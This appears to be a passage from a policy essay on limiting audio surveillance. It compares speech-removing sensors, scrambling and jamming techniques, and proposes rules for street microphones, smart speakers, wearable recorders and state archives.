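The original sound never reaches the disk. A frame contains about one word, so an isolated mistake reveals little. But a detector that missed 5 percent of an hour's conversation would still leave about 450 words in the recording, and the missed words might be consecutive if someone was speaking quietly. Deletion also removes every other sound in the frame, including a gunshot during an argument. Losing those sounds matters less for research. *The Sounds of Home* (2024) describes week-long recordings from eight homes, with speech deleted so that others could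 study household sounds.

Scrambling keeps more of the background. *Enforcing Speech Content Privacy in Environmental Sound Recordings using Segment-wise Waveform Reversal* (2025) describes software that finds speech, separates it from other sounds, and reverses short pieces of it. An older technique replaces vowels with pre-recorded ones. Liaqat, Nemati, Rahman and colleagues tested whether software could still detect coughs afterwards. Other researchers masked parts of spoken commands on a cheap microcontroller, then checked whether a server could still identify what the speaker wanted.

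A different approach is to record only sounds outside the range of speech. Iravantchi, Ahuja and colleagues built a device that does this and used it to recognise everyday activities (*PrivacyMic*, 2021).

| Method | How much speech remained | How well the useful task worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing short pieces | 97.9% word error rate | Recognition of other sounds fell by 2.7% |
| Replacing vowels | 7% of words recognisable | 75.75% accuracy on coughs, against 75.86% unfiltered |
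| Masking spoken commands | Up to 81.6% word error rate | 81.2% of requests understood |
| Recording outside the speech range | No listener could transcribe it | Over 95% accuracy on activities |

These numbers are encouraging, particularly for the cough detector, which lost almost nothing. But they come from different tests, and an error rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. Someone who knows where the software cut the speech could play the pieces backwards again. Cutting at random points makes this harder but slightly lowers sound quality. The Kirigami project managed to recover speech from sound features, which is a reason for caution.

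Most of these filters are also software, so an update could switch them off. A filter in a fixed circuit is safer because the words never reach the processor. *PrivacyMic* suggests this could work well at home. The approach is less promising for streets because the sensor relies on very high frequencies, which fade quickly in air, so much of the signal it needs from distant gunshots would be lost.

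### Jamming and voice masking

People can also interfere with microphones themselves. In 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago built a bracelet that emits ultrasound, which nearby microphones convert into noise. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2022) describes software that predicts what a person is about to say and plays quiet noise designed to confuse transcription. The noise raised an older transcription system's word error rate from 11.3 to 80.2 percent. Training that system on disguised speech reduced the error rate only to 52.5 percent.

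Jammers can hide the exact words of a conversation much better than its topic. An operator could also keep the recording and wait for software that can recover more of the speech. Jammers have to be close enough to overwhelm a microphone, and they may disrupt a neighbour's hearing aid or emergency call. They are worth having for a journalist meeting a source but are a poor basis for public policy.

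### The case for permitting more capture

Some of these rules would harm people who have good reasons to record. An employee's only proof of harassment may be a secret recording, which all-party consent laws can make a crime. Doctors would lose time if AI scribes became too risky to use. A person who records their own conversation and keeps it is also doing little that resembles mass capture. One-party consent for participants, with strict limits on what the supplier may do with the recording, therefore looks better than requiring everyone's permission.

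Mass recording is harder to argue against when the aim is to solve violent crimes. American police fail to solve roughly four in ten murders, and they can't wiretap an attacker nobody suspects. A city could encrypt its recordings and open a few minutes only when a judge approved. Transcription costs so little that such a system might seem worthwhile if it helped solve even a handful of murders. Software that discards everything irrelevant could also intrude less than an officer listening in.

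Nobody has shown that it would solve those murders, and street microphones record ordinary conversation poorly. The harms are easier to predict. The NSA, Unit 8200 and American prisons all found further uses for calls they had stored, and a later government could change the rules for a sealed archive in a day. Schneier argues that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, a harm that occurs even if nobody opens the archive.

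A fair test would start in taxis or on buses, with recorders that someone has to switch on, because the microphones there are close and passengers can see a sign. An independent team could count the crimes that sound helped to solve and that would not have been solved from pictures alone. A high count would make the case for more recording in vehicles much stronger, and a count near zero would be a good reason to stop.

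### Which combination suits each setting

| Option | Whom it binds | Can outsiders check it? | After a software update | Cost to legitimate uses | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription counts as interception | State, companies, wearers | Mostly through lawsuits | Still applies | Captions need an exception | Prosecutors, victims |
| Ban on public bodies' speech-capturing microphones | State and its contractors | Yes, by inspection | Still applies | Low | Regulators, courts |
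| Warrants for searches | State | Only through logs and courts | Still applies | Slower investigations | Judges |
| Purchase limits | Federal agencies | Partly | Still apply | Some lost leads | Courts |
| Local approval | City agencies | Partly | Works if new uses need a vote | Delay | Councils, residents |
| Registers, contracts and audits | Cities and suppliers | Yes, with a right to test | Works if tests continue | Low | Cities |
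| Private lawsuits | Mostly companies | Yes, through disclosed evidence | Still apply | High if damages are excessive | Victims |
| Recording lights | Manufacturers, wearers | Yes, for the light | May fail | Low | Prosecutors |
| On-device processing, short buffers | Whoever adopts them | With difficulty | Easily reversed | Low, except for memory aids | Usually nobody |
| Hardware switches | Device owners | Yes | Still work | Low | The owner |
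| Speech-removing sensors | Whoever installs them | Yes, with testing | Safe only in fixed circuits | Some lost sounds | Buyers, regulators |
| Jamming and masking | Nearby microphones | Yes, with testing | Better transcription may defeat them | Can disrupt hearing aids and calls | The user |

On **streets**, the law should ban public bodies from storing or transcribing conversation from fixed microphones. Detectors for gunshots or noise could stay if they remove speech before storage, pass regular tests and appear on a register. A council should have to approve any new function. Adopting these rules now would cause little disruption because cities don't yet depend on street transcripts. Removing a system after police have built their work around it would be much harder.

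**Homes** need a different approach because people have good reasons to own smart speakers. Every speaker should have a hardware switch and save recordings only if the customer opts in. Treating stored accidental recordings as interceptions would protect visitors and partners who never accepted the terms. Private lawsuits should remain available, with one award per person so that a small mistake can't bankrupt a company. Police who want to use a speaker as a live bug should have to meet the full wiretap standard.

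**Worn devices** are the hardest to govern because inspectors and councils cannot see how strangers use them. The law should put most of the duty on manufacturers. Devices should give a visible signal, delete captions quickly, and store other people's words only if those people agree or the wearer has a medical need. Participants could still deliberately record their own conversations, but suppliers should not train AI on those recordings or make voiceprints from them without the other speakers' permission. A few wearers would ignore the rules, but default settings matter more when millions of people own the same product.

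**State archives** need the strictest limits because outsiders can check them least. Legislatures should ban the bulk collection of conversations except for a narrow purpose approved by an independent court. Agencies should have to delete what they collect by a short deadline, including transcripts, voiceprints and trained models. They should also need a warrant to search for a person, and should not be able to buy data they may not collect. These rules should protect foreigners too. The main American proposals don't, so people in the Bahamas or the West Bank would have to rely on foreign courts, leaks or encryption.
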